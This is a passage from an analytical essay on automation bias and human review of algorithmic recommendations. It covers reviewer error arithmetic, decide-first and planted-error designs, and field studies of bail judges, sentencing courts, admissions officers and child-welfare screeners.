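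Wang and Baiocchi propose starting and stopping the software's advice at different times for different people. Comparing experienced users with first-time users would show the effect of habit. Taking the software away from experienced users would show whether they had become worse at doing the job without it. An employer could do the same with its recruiters, and would learn more than from a one-day training exercise in which everyone knows the software might be wrong. Field studies of judges and admissions staff come closer to real conditions than most laboratory work.

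### When a reviewer adds more errors than she removes

As Huq's example of appeals showed, a reviewer can add errors by overriding decisions that were right. Whether she adds more than she removes depends partly on how good the machine is. Let $e$ be the share of the machine's decisions that are wrong, $c$ the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and $w$ the share of correct decisions that she wrongly overrides. The share of decisions that are wrong after review is

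$$e(1-c) + (1-e)w.$$

The table shows what happens to 1,000 decisions if she catches 40% of the machine's errors and wrongly overrides 5% of its correct decisions.

| Machine's error rate | Errors before review | Errors she misses | Errors she adds | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 300 | 180 | 35 | 215 |
| 10% | 100 | 60 | 45 | 105 |
| 2% | 20 | 12 | 49 | 61 |

Her review is a clear improvement when the machine is bad, roughly neutral when its error rate is 10%, and harmful when it is 2%. She hasn't become less skilled. A better machine simply gives her fewer errors to catch and more correct decisions to spoil. Review reduces the total number of errors only if

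$$e > \frac{w}{w+c},$$

which for this reviewer means an error rate above about 11%.

With the best machine, only eight of the reviewer's 57 overrides are right. Her review would reduce errors only if she wrongly overrode fewer than about one in 120 of the machine's correct decisions. Few people are that consistent when they mark essays or judge strangers.

In practice, a reviewer would probably adapt. As she came to trust the software, she might override it less often, which would lower $w$, but the evidence on reliable automation suggests she would also catch a smaller share of its errors. If she stopped overriding it altogether, her review would have no effect, but the authority could still advertise that a human reviews every decision.

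The total also gives every error equal weight. If the 1,000 decisions were all dismissals and the machine was wrong in 10% of them, review would cut wrongful dismissals from 100 to 60, but 45 people would keep jobs they should have lost. As with Huq's appeals, that result could be worthwhile. The case for review is weaker for decisions such as ranking applicants, where moving one person up by mistake moves someone else down.

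### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

The most promising remedy is to have reviewers form their own view before they see the software's recommendation. Ziadeh and Knoche report that people rely on AI more when they see its recommendation first, and that forming a hypothesis and then checking it against the AI can help them use the AI better and decide more accurately.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and her colleagues tested three ways to make people rely less on an AI's wrong suggestions, using a task in which people changed meals to cut carbohydrates. Some participants had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than showing the suggestion with an explanation did. But participants gave their lowest ratings to the designs that helped most,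 so an employer that chooses software by what its managers enjoy using may choose badly.

Deciding first also causes some errors, because people tend to stay with their first answer even when the software is right. It takes more time too. A lecturer who has to mark every essay before she sees the AI's mark gets a second opinion but does no less marking. A university could ask her to do this only for a random fifth of the essays and for all those near a grade boundary.

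If the software stores the manager's first view, the recommendation and her final decision, the authority would also have a record that lets a worker see whether the recommendation changed her mind. Uber could not show the Amsterdam court any such record. The records would also reveal if a manager always entered her first view within three seconds, too quickly to have considered the case.

### Withholding advice and planting errors

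Software can withhold its recommendation in some cases, so that the reviewer has to decide without it. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes the benefit of intermittently returning control to the operator as well established, and reproduces it in a computer model of human monitoring. In an office, the software could withhold its recommendation for one file in ten, chosen at random. This should keep the manager in practice, and it lets the employer compare the manager's decisions with and without AI. But one worker in ten would get a different procedure, which the employer should disclose.

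Planted errors test the reviewer more directly. Airport security software, for example, inserts fake images of weapons into X-rays of luggage to see whether screeners notice them. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in half of the images, but 30% when they appeared in 1%. Planting errors makes errors more common, so it might make reviewers more alert as well as measure how alert they are. However, the benefit may not carry over to judging whether a dismissal is fair, which isn't much like looking for a knife in a suitcase.

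Planting errors measures how often a manager catches them, which is useful even if it doesn't make her more alert. If an employer plants 50 errors and the manager catches 20, her catch rate is about 40%, with a margin of error of roughly 14 percentage points. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, because a manager who spots an attendance score of 900 out of 100 may still miss protected leave that a clerk recorded as absence. The employer must also make sure that no planted error takes effect, or a worker could receive a fake dismissal.

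### Warnings, explanations and stated uncertainty

Warnings are easy to issue, but they can make reviewers suspicious of good and bad advice alike. Suppose a warning raises the catch rate in the table from 40% to 60% and wrongful overrides from 5% to 10%. Errors after review then fall from 215 to 190 per 1,000 cases if the machine is wrong 30% of the time, but rise from 105 to 130 if it is wrong 10% of the time. A general warning such as the one Wisconsin attaches to COMPAS scores doesn't tell the judge which scores to doubt, so it may make judges more suspicious of accurate and inaccurate scores alike.

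Wilson and colleagues had some participants take an implicit association test before screening résumés. The test measures how quickly people pair racial groups with ideas such as high status, and employers often use similar tests in bias training. These participants seemed to make less stereotyped choices, with shifts of about 13%. But none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, so this result alone doesn't justify buying such training.

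Explanations have also had mixed results. They had no effect on the Dutch police officers' trust in recommendations. Ziadeh and Knoche found some studies in which counterfactual explanations made people consider a recommendation for longer, and others in which they only added mental work. A fluent explanation might also make wrong advice more persuasive. A worker still has a claim to an explanation, because she may notice that it cites an absence that never happened, even if it sounds reasonable to the reviewer.

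Information about reliability helped some people in the West Point experiment. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when told the adviser had been extensively tested and trained, and in 4.6% when told that testing and training were still under way. Members of the public changed theirs at nearly the same rate in both cases, 11.7% and 11.4%. These descriptions covered the adviser in general, but a reviewer would benefit more from knowing how likely the software is to be wrong about the file she is reviewing.

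If the software can estimate how likely each decision is to be wrong, an authority can send only the doubtful cases for review. For example, the machine that makes 100 errors in 1,000 decisions might make 80 of them in the 200 cases it rates most doubtful. If the reviewer from the table checks only those 200, she misses 48 errors and adds six. With the 20 errors in the unreviewed cases, the total is 74, compared with 105 when she reviews everything and 100 when she reviews nothing.

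She would also have five times as long for each case. Research on workload suggests this would help, though the evidence for lower caseloads is mostly indirect. Ziadeh and Knoche report that people depend more on AI as the number of factors to consider rises, and the participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment had less than a minute per résumé. More time alone may not be enough, since a manager can still approve every case without using the extra time.

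Selective review misses errors that the software makes with high confidence. The driver's leave would be one, because nothing in a neatly recorded absence looks uncertain. Selective review also leaves 800 people without a human decision, which is acceptable to someone who cares mainly about accuracy but not to someone who thinks a person must always decide. Letting any of the 800 ask for a review would help with both problems, because the people affected can often spot errors that the software doesn't flag.

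### Ben Green's case against relying on oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee the algorithms governments use. He objected that people mostly can't do what these policies expect, such as recognizing when an algorithm is wrong or biased, and that the policies make flawed systems look acceptable. An agency that might have had to abandon an unreliable tool can keep it by pointing to the person who makes the final decision. If something goes wrong, that person takes the blame instead of the vendor and the officials who bought the tool.

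The Loomis ruling illustrates the second objection. Wisconsin's Supreme Court would have found it much harder to approve COMPAS, a tool that neither side could explain, if the score had determined the sentence without a judge.

Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, an article by researchers who worked on the résumé experiment, argues that policies requiring a human in the loop don't address how AI bias passes into people's choices. Wilson and colleagues still want to keep people in hiring for their flexibility, accountability and moral capacity, but they want developers to test the person and the software together.

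The best reply to Green, as their position suggests, is that a badly designed check proves little about a good one. The people in many experiments had only minutes, no stake in the outcome and no way to gather more evidence. A reviewer who forms her own view first, hears from the worker and can open the original records is much better placed to catch errors. The driver's leave approval was in an email that a reviewer could read without any special knowledge of algorithms.

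Green would accept some of this, since he didn't argue for leaving algorithms unsupervised. He wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and put that justification to democratic review before adopting the system. The disagreement is therefore mostly about the burden of proof. Many current rules let an agency assume that a human check works until someone shows that it doesn't. Green would require the agency to show that it works, and the experiments support him, since reviewers fail often enough that agencies shouldn't assume they will succeed.

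That evidence would have to include how many of the overrides were right and how many errors got through, as well as the number of overrides. Courts and regulators reasonably treat a reviewer who never disagrees with the software as a bad sign, and Colorado's rules count decisions against the software as evidence of independent judgment, but a manager could satisfy such a test by rejecting one recommendation in 20 at random. An authority can estimate both the correct overrides and the missed errors for attendance records, where a second person can check the facts. It often can't do so for an essay that might deserve 62 or 68, so a university that promises human review of such marks is asking students to trust a check whose quality nobody has measured.

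## What happened when real decision-makers received AI recommendations

Most of the laboratory evidence on automation bias comes from people whose choices had no consequences for anyone. Researchers have also studied judges, admissions officers and caseworkers who used algorithmic advice in their own jobs. The judges rejected much of the advice. This does not necessarily contradict the laboratory findings, because over-reliance means following advice that other information shows to be wrong, and a judge who rejects plenty of good advice can still do that.

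### A randomized trial in Dane County

The data for comparing a Wisconsin judge with the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) came from a trial meant mainly to test whether seeing the score improves the judge's decisions. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, explain that a court employee numbered the cases in the order they arrived. Clerks calculated the PSA for every case, but gave the judge a printout of the scores, the recommendation and the facts behind them only if the case number was even. In every case the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes also heard from the defense lawyer about the defendant's job and family.

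Seeing the score made little difference overall. Across 1,891 first arrests, cash bail was set in about a quarter of cases whether or not the judge saw the score. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in how often the judge set bail needlessly or released someone who then missed court or committed a crime.

Imai and colleagues found tentative signs that the score made the judge more lenient toward women at every level of risk and stricter toward higher-risk men. This would have widened an existing gap between men and women, even though the PSA doesn't use gender. Only 400 of the defendants were women, and the data were preliminary.

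### Why 70% agreement doesn't show over-reliance

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges who saw the PSA followed it 70% of the time. This might sound like heavy reliance, but a judge and a formula that both look at criminal records will often agree without either influencing the other. The useful comparison is with the judge's decisions when the printout was missing. The counts in the 2024 preprint by Ben-Michael and colleagues allow this comparison, and they show that 70% is actually the figure for cases where the judge did not see the score:

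| | Judge didn't see the score | Judge saw the score |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail set when the score recommended it | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Cash bail set when the score recommended release | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Cash bail set overall | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Even 70% is not far above chance. If someone had shuffled the recommendations at random among the cases in the first column, about 57% would still have matched the judge's decisions, because both usually favored release.

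Seeing the score raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about four points either way. Let $A_0$ be the rate of agreement without the score and $A_1$ the rate with it. The share of disagreements that the score removed is

$$\frac{A_1-A_0}{1-A_0} = \frac{0.755-0.699}{1-0.699} \approx 0.19.$$

So the judge followed the score's recommendation in roughly one in five of the cases where they would otherwise have decided differently. Some of these decisions changed to bail and others to release, which is why the total hardly moved.

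Whether this was over-reliance depends on how many of the changes were mistakes. Let $m$ be the share of all decisions that the score changed, and $r$ the share of those changes that were right. The error rate then changes by

$$m(1-2r).$$

If the score changed 5.6% of decisions, errors would fall by only 1.1 percentage points if 60% of the changes were right, and rise by as much if 60% were wrong. A trial of this size would probably miss a difference that small. So the finding that errors didn't change is good evidence that the score had no large effect on them, but the judge may still have followed bad advice as readily as good advice.

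Ben-Michael and colleagues found no evidence that seeing the recommendations helped the judge choose which ones to override. They also estimated when a court should show the judge the score. The best policy for preventing new crimes was to show it only when the defendant had fairly high risk scores for both missing court and committing a new crime, as well as a flag for violence. This would have reduced wrong decisions by about one percentage point compared with never showing the score.

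### Mercy and race in Virginia

Virginia's courts began using risk scores in the early 2000s when sentencing people for nonviolent felonies and sex offenses. Nonviolent offenders who scored below a cutoff were recommended for diversion, a sentence without jail or prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared people just below the cutoff with people just above it. The two groups posed nearly the same risk, so any sharp difference in their sentences must have come from the recommendation. People just below the cutoff were six percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

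The recommendation clearly influenced judges, but they diverted fewer than half of the people it covered. Judges gave shorter sentences to people with low scores and longer ones to people with high scores, so total incarceration for nonviolent offenses stayed the same. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, as it should have if the scores had helped judges pick out the riskiest people. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

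Many of the departures concerned age. Young people reoffend more, so the formula gave them higher scores, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. After Virginia adopted the scores, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by four percentage points relative to older defendants'. Stevenson and Doleac estimated that it would have risen by 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation.

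In the published version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) interpret the pattern of judges' departures from the recommendations as a sign that judges had aims other than preventing crime. If preventing crime were their only aim, these departures would be algorithm aversion. But a judge who thinks a 19-year-old is less to blame can believe the prediction and still reject the recommendation. This interpretation supports people who want a human to decide because a human can show mercy.

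Statewide, there was no sign that the scores widened the gap in sentencing between Black and white defendants, though the data could not rule out a moderate increase in Black defendants' relative sentence length. The gap did widen in the courts where the scores had the most influence. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges in those courts were also more likely to show leniency to a white defendant with a high score than to a Black defendant with the same score. A defendant told only that a human had the final say would not know about this difference in leniency.

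### Which judges' overrides helped

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The law told them to consider only whether a defendant would miss court or be arrested again, whereas Virginia's judges could weigh blame and punishment. The narrower standard makes it easier to tell whether an override was a mistake. The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between 2016 and 2020.

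The judges overrode 18% of recommendations. They rejected about 12% of the recommendations to release and more than half of the recommendations to detain. The recommendations still affected the judges' decisions. Where the recommendation switched from release to detention, the share of defendants released fell by nearly 14 percentage points.

To measure the quality of the overrides, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a judge would not look worse merely for being stricter or more lenient. If a judge released 80 of every 100 defendants, the researchers estimated how many of the 80 lowest-scoring defendants would have missed court or been arrested. As in the New York bail study by Kleinberg and colleagues, cases were assigned to judges almost at random, which helped the researchers estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved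 if released.

On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed hearings and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%. Nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm. Nearly 70% would have done better by choosing at random which recommendations to override. The other tenth beat the algorithm, and their decisions were also fairer. They were only about six people, so what they had in common is at best weak evidence of why they did better.

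The stronger and weaker judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on the facts it used, but they used other information differently. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicted little, and too little to warnings from pretrial staff about things like a threat to a victim. They also jailed more low-risk defendants after handling a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. In a survey about setting money bail, the weaker judges ranked race as far more important than the stronger judges did, while the stronger judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and ability to pay.

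A count of overrides, which Colorado's rules accept as evidence of independent judgment, would therefore not have identified the good judges.

These results seem to conflict with those from Dane County, where the judge did better than the PSA. As with the New York study, this is partly because Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, while the Dane County comparison included the PSA's cutoff for cash bail. They also studied a different tool, which the city had built and tested on its own defendants.

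The procedure in the mid-Atlantic city also gave defendants little of what people want from a human decision. Judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing. Hearings took place by video and generally lasted less than five minutes, and judges rarely asked the defendant a question. A defendant whose sister had promised to drive him to court would have had almost no chance to say so before the judge decided.

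### When following the advice is safer for the judge

The strongest field evidence that recommendations sway judges comes from Kentucky. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases with and without a recommendation to the judge. In marginal cases, which could have gone either way, recommendations to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, explains that adding recommendations changed judges' decisions even when the predictions stayed the same. So the judges were responding to more than information about risk.

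Albright suggests that a recommendation lets a judge share the blame for a mistake, such as when she releases someone the algorithm recommended releasing and he commits a robbery. Stevenson and Doleac offer a similar explanation for an odd result in Virginia. The state designed its score for sex offenders so that it could only authorize longer sentences, yet sentences for these offenses fell overall. A low score may have protected judges who wanted to be lenient but feared bad press. Stevenson and Doleac present this as a hypothesis and did not test it directly.

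Fear of blame can also make judges harsher. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. They returned to normal soon afterward, and the rate of missed hearings and new arrests barely changed. Presumably the judges followed the algorithm more often because disagreeing with it had become riskier for them, not because they trusted it more.

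If a judge follows a doubtful recommendation because doing so is safer for her, training her to spot errors would not help much. Publishing the recommendation in every case could make the problem worse, because a judge who departed from it would be easier to attack.

### Two scores for the same college applicant

Researchers can't easily count admissions officers' errors, because no later event shows whether a university admitted the right people. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) instead examines whether a different score would have changed the decision on an applicant. The researchers worked with a selective American university that received 19,545 applications in its main 2022 round.

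Lee and colleagues built two models to predict whether the university would admit an applicant, using the same method but slightly different years of past decisions. The models were about equally accurate overall, but they gave 73% of applicants different scores on a scale of 1 to 10. For each application, officers saw the score from one model, chosen at random, and didn't know which model it was. The researchers could therefore compare applicants whose higher score was shown with those whose lower score was shown, without deliberately giving anyone a worse model.

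Among applicants whose two scores differed, the university admitted about 4.4% of those shown with the higher score and 4.0% of those shown with the lower one. The difference of 0.42 percentage points was not statistically significant. The effect did not consistently increase with the gap between the scores, and there was no clear effect among applicants with a 9 or 10 from either model.

Lee and colleagues conclude that the data rule out effects larger than about one percentage point. Few of these applicants were admitted, so a smaller effect could still change their chances considerably. The experiment can't exclude an increase from 4% to 5%, which would improve an applicant's chances by a quarter. An applicant who was rejected because the university picked the other model might reasonably want to know that.

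The experiment also can't show why the score had so little effect. Officers may have ignored it, or used it but reasonably treated a 6 and a 7 as the same. The university presented the score as a rough guide to which applications deserved attention, and never admitted or rejected anyone on the score alone. Officers also read essays and recommendation letters. Software that recommends rejecting a job applicant could easily influence a busy recruiter more than this score influenced the officers.

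### Caseworkers, employers and teachers

Research by De-Arteaga and others, described by Lee and colleagues, tested over-reliance directly by looking at how staff who screen calls about child abuse and neglect responded when software showed them incorrect risk scores. The staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it sometimes required a supervisor's approval. Cheng and others studied a similar tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, and found that workers narrowed the gap between the rates at which Black and white children's cases went forward, from 20% under the algorithm alone to 9%.

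These workers seem to have caught errors that participants in laboratory studies often miss. They had other information about the family and knew from experience what a serious case looked like. A reviewer who sees only the score and the data behind it would be much less likely to notice an error.

The evidence from employers is more favorable to the software. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, in which hiring managers who often overrode algorithmic or evidence-based guidance made worse hires. Their problem was closer to algorithm aversion than to automation bias. But the study was about hiring, and a manager may treat a recommendation to dismiss someone differently, particularly if she has worked with him for years.

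None of these field studies observed teachers confirming or changing marks that AI had proposed. The admissions experiment comes closest, but it is only loosely comparable. An admissions officer weighs a score among many other things, while a lecturer who receives a proposed 62 already has a complete answer to the question she must decide. She may also have 49 more essays to mark, so she could be easier to sway than the admissions officers were.

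### Whether judges really show little over-reliance

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from the research on courts that risk scores have had very modest effects, and that the evidence "does not suggest over-reliance". They think this should ease fears of automation bias, and point out that the scores' influence in Virginia declined over time. They are right that judges don't routinely rubber-stamp risk scores, since the overrides in Virginia and the mid-Atlantic city would be hard to explain if judges did.

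The stronger claim about over-reliance is less well supported. The review doesn't cite Albright's Kentucky study, which shows a large effect in close cases. It also describes the results of a meta-analysis of 22 studies as small, although risk assessment tools reduced the odds of incarceration by 37%. If courts had previously locked up half of defendants, that reduction would bring the share down to about 39%. More than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias, so the true effect may be much smaller, but evidence this weak offers no reassurance about over-reliance.

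The design of the Dane County trial may also hide some of the score's influence. The same judge decided cases with and without the printout. If seeing the printouts made the judge worry more about missed hearings, that worry would carry over to the cases without one, and comparing the two groups would understate the score's influence. Wang and Baiocchi show that trials of this kind give biased results when people's behavior changes with repeated use, for example when automation bias grows. Imai and colleagues tested for influence from one case to the next and found none, but acknowledged that their test may have been too weak to detect it. A judge who sees a score only half the time also gets regular practice deciding without it, unlike a judge whose court uses it in every case.

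How much judges rely on risk scores also depends on the tools. Most risk scores in use are simple formulas built with traditional statistics. The PSA adds up points for facts that the judge can read on the same printout. An experienced judge may reasonably think that such a formula adds little to what she already knows, so ignoring it takes no special vigilance. More accurate software would deserve more trust, and judges would probably give it. Their low reliance on risk scores is therefore poor evidence of how they would treat an AI system that was right 98% of the time.

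Nearly all of this research is also American. Many American judges face elections, and their courts have argued about risk scores in public for years. A career judge in Germany or France might worry less about voters and more about clearing her caseload, and it's unclear whether she would follow the software more or less than an American judge.

### Why courts and laboratories give different results

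Part of the disagreement comes from what researchers measure. Laboratory researchers can deliberately give people a wrong recommendation and count how many follow it, while researchers studying courts usually measure the average effect of all the advice, right and wrong, on all cases. Even if a judge followed every bad recommendation in close cases, the average effect could still be unremarkable, because most cases aren't close.

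The studies also differ in the kinds of cases they cover. In the résumé experiment by Wilson and colleagues, most of the candidates were evenly matched, so even slight trust in the AI could determine whom people picked. The large effects in courts also appeared in cases where a small influence could change the decision, such as Kentucky's marginal cases. If this explanation is right, people with close cases are the most exposed to faulty recommendations, and they are also the people for whom a successful challenge is most likely to change the result.

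Close decisions can't be the whole explanation, because admissions officers also faced many of them and the score barely affected their decisions. But they received a score without a recommendation, and they had a thick file to weigh against it. Kentucky's judges got an explicit recommendation that could protect them from blame. Participants in the résumé experiment had little time and no way to find out more. These differences fit the results, but no one has varied them one at a time with real decision-makers, so it isn't clear which matters most.

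### Scores and drafted text

A judge who is given a drafted ruling also gets reasons for it, which she would have to find herself if she had only a score. If a judge in a bail case sees only that a defendant scores 4 out of 6 for risk, she still has to look at the file to explain her decision. Suppose software instead gives her a page recommending bail. The page describes two missed hearings but doesn't mention that the defendant's sister has promised to drive him. The judge may never learn about the sister, and reading the page carefully wouldn't help, because every sentence in it is true.

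Rejecting a draft also takes more work than ignoring a score of 4, because a judge who disagrees with three pages of reasons has to write three pages of her own. The referees in Nevada's benefits plan would have faced the same extra work. A well-written draft may also make its conclusion seem more certain than the evidence justifies, especially if the judge hadn't yet formed a view.

Drafts have one advantage over scores because they put claims into words that someone can check. If a draft says that the defendant missed a hearing but omits that he was in hospital, his lawyer can correct it. A score of 4 could hide the same mistake. But the lawyer can correct the mistake only if she sees the draft or the judge copies the claim into the ruling.

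Dyevre and Shahvaroughi left document generation out of their review, so their conclusion doesn't extend to drafted rulings. The withdrawn Neals and Wingate orders show that judges can issue rulings containing invented text, but those drafts hadn't gone through the usual checks, so they are poor evidence of how judges respond to a draft they have read properly. Over-reliance on drafts would also be harder to measure than over-reliance on recommendations. Researchers can count how often bail decisions match a recommendation, then check whether the defendants came to court. If a judge changes three words in a ten-page draft, the draft may have been excellent or she may have skimmed it, and researchers have no similar outcome to check.
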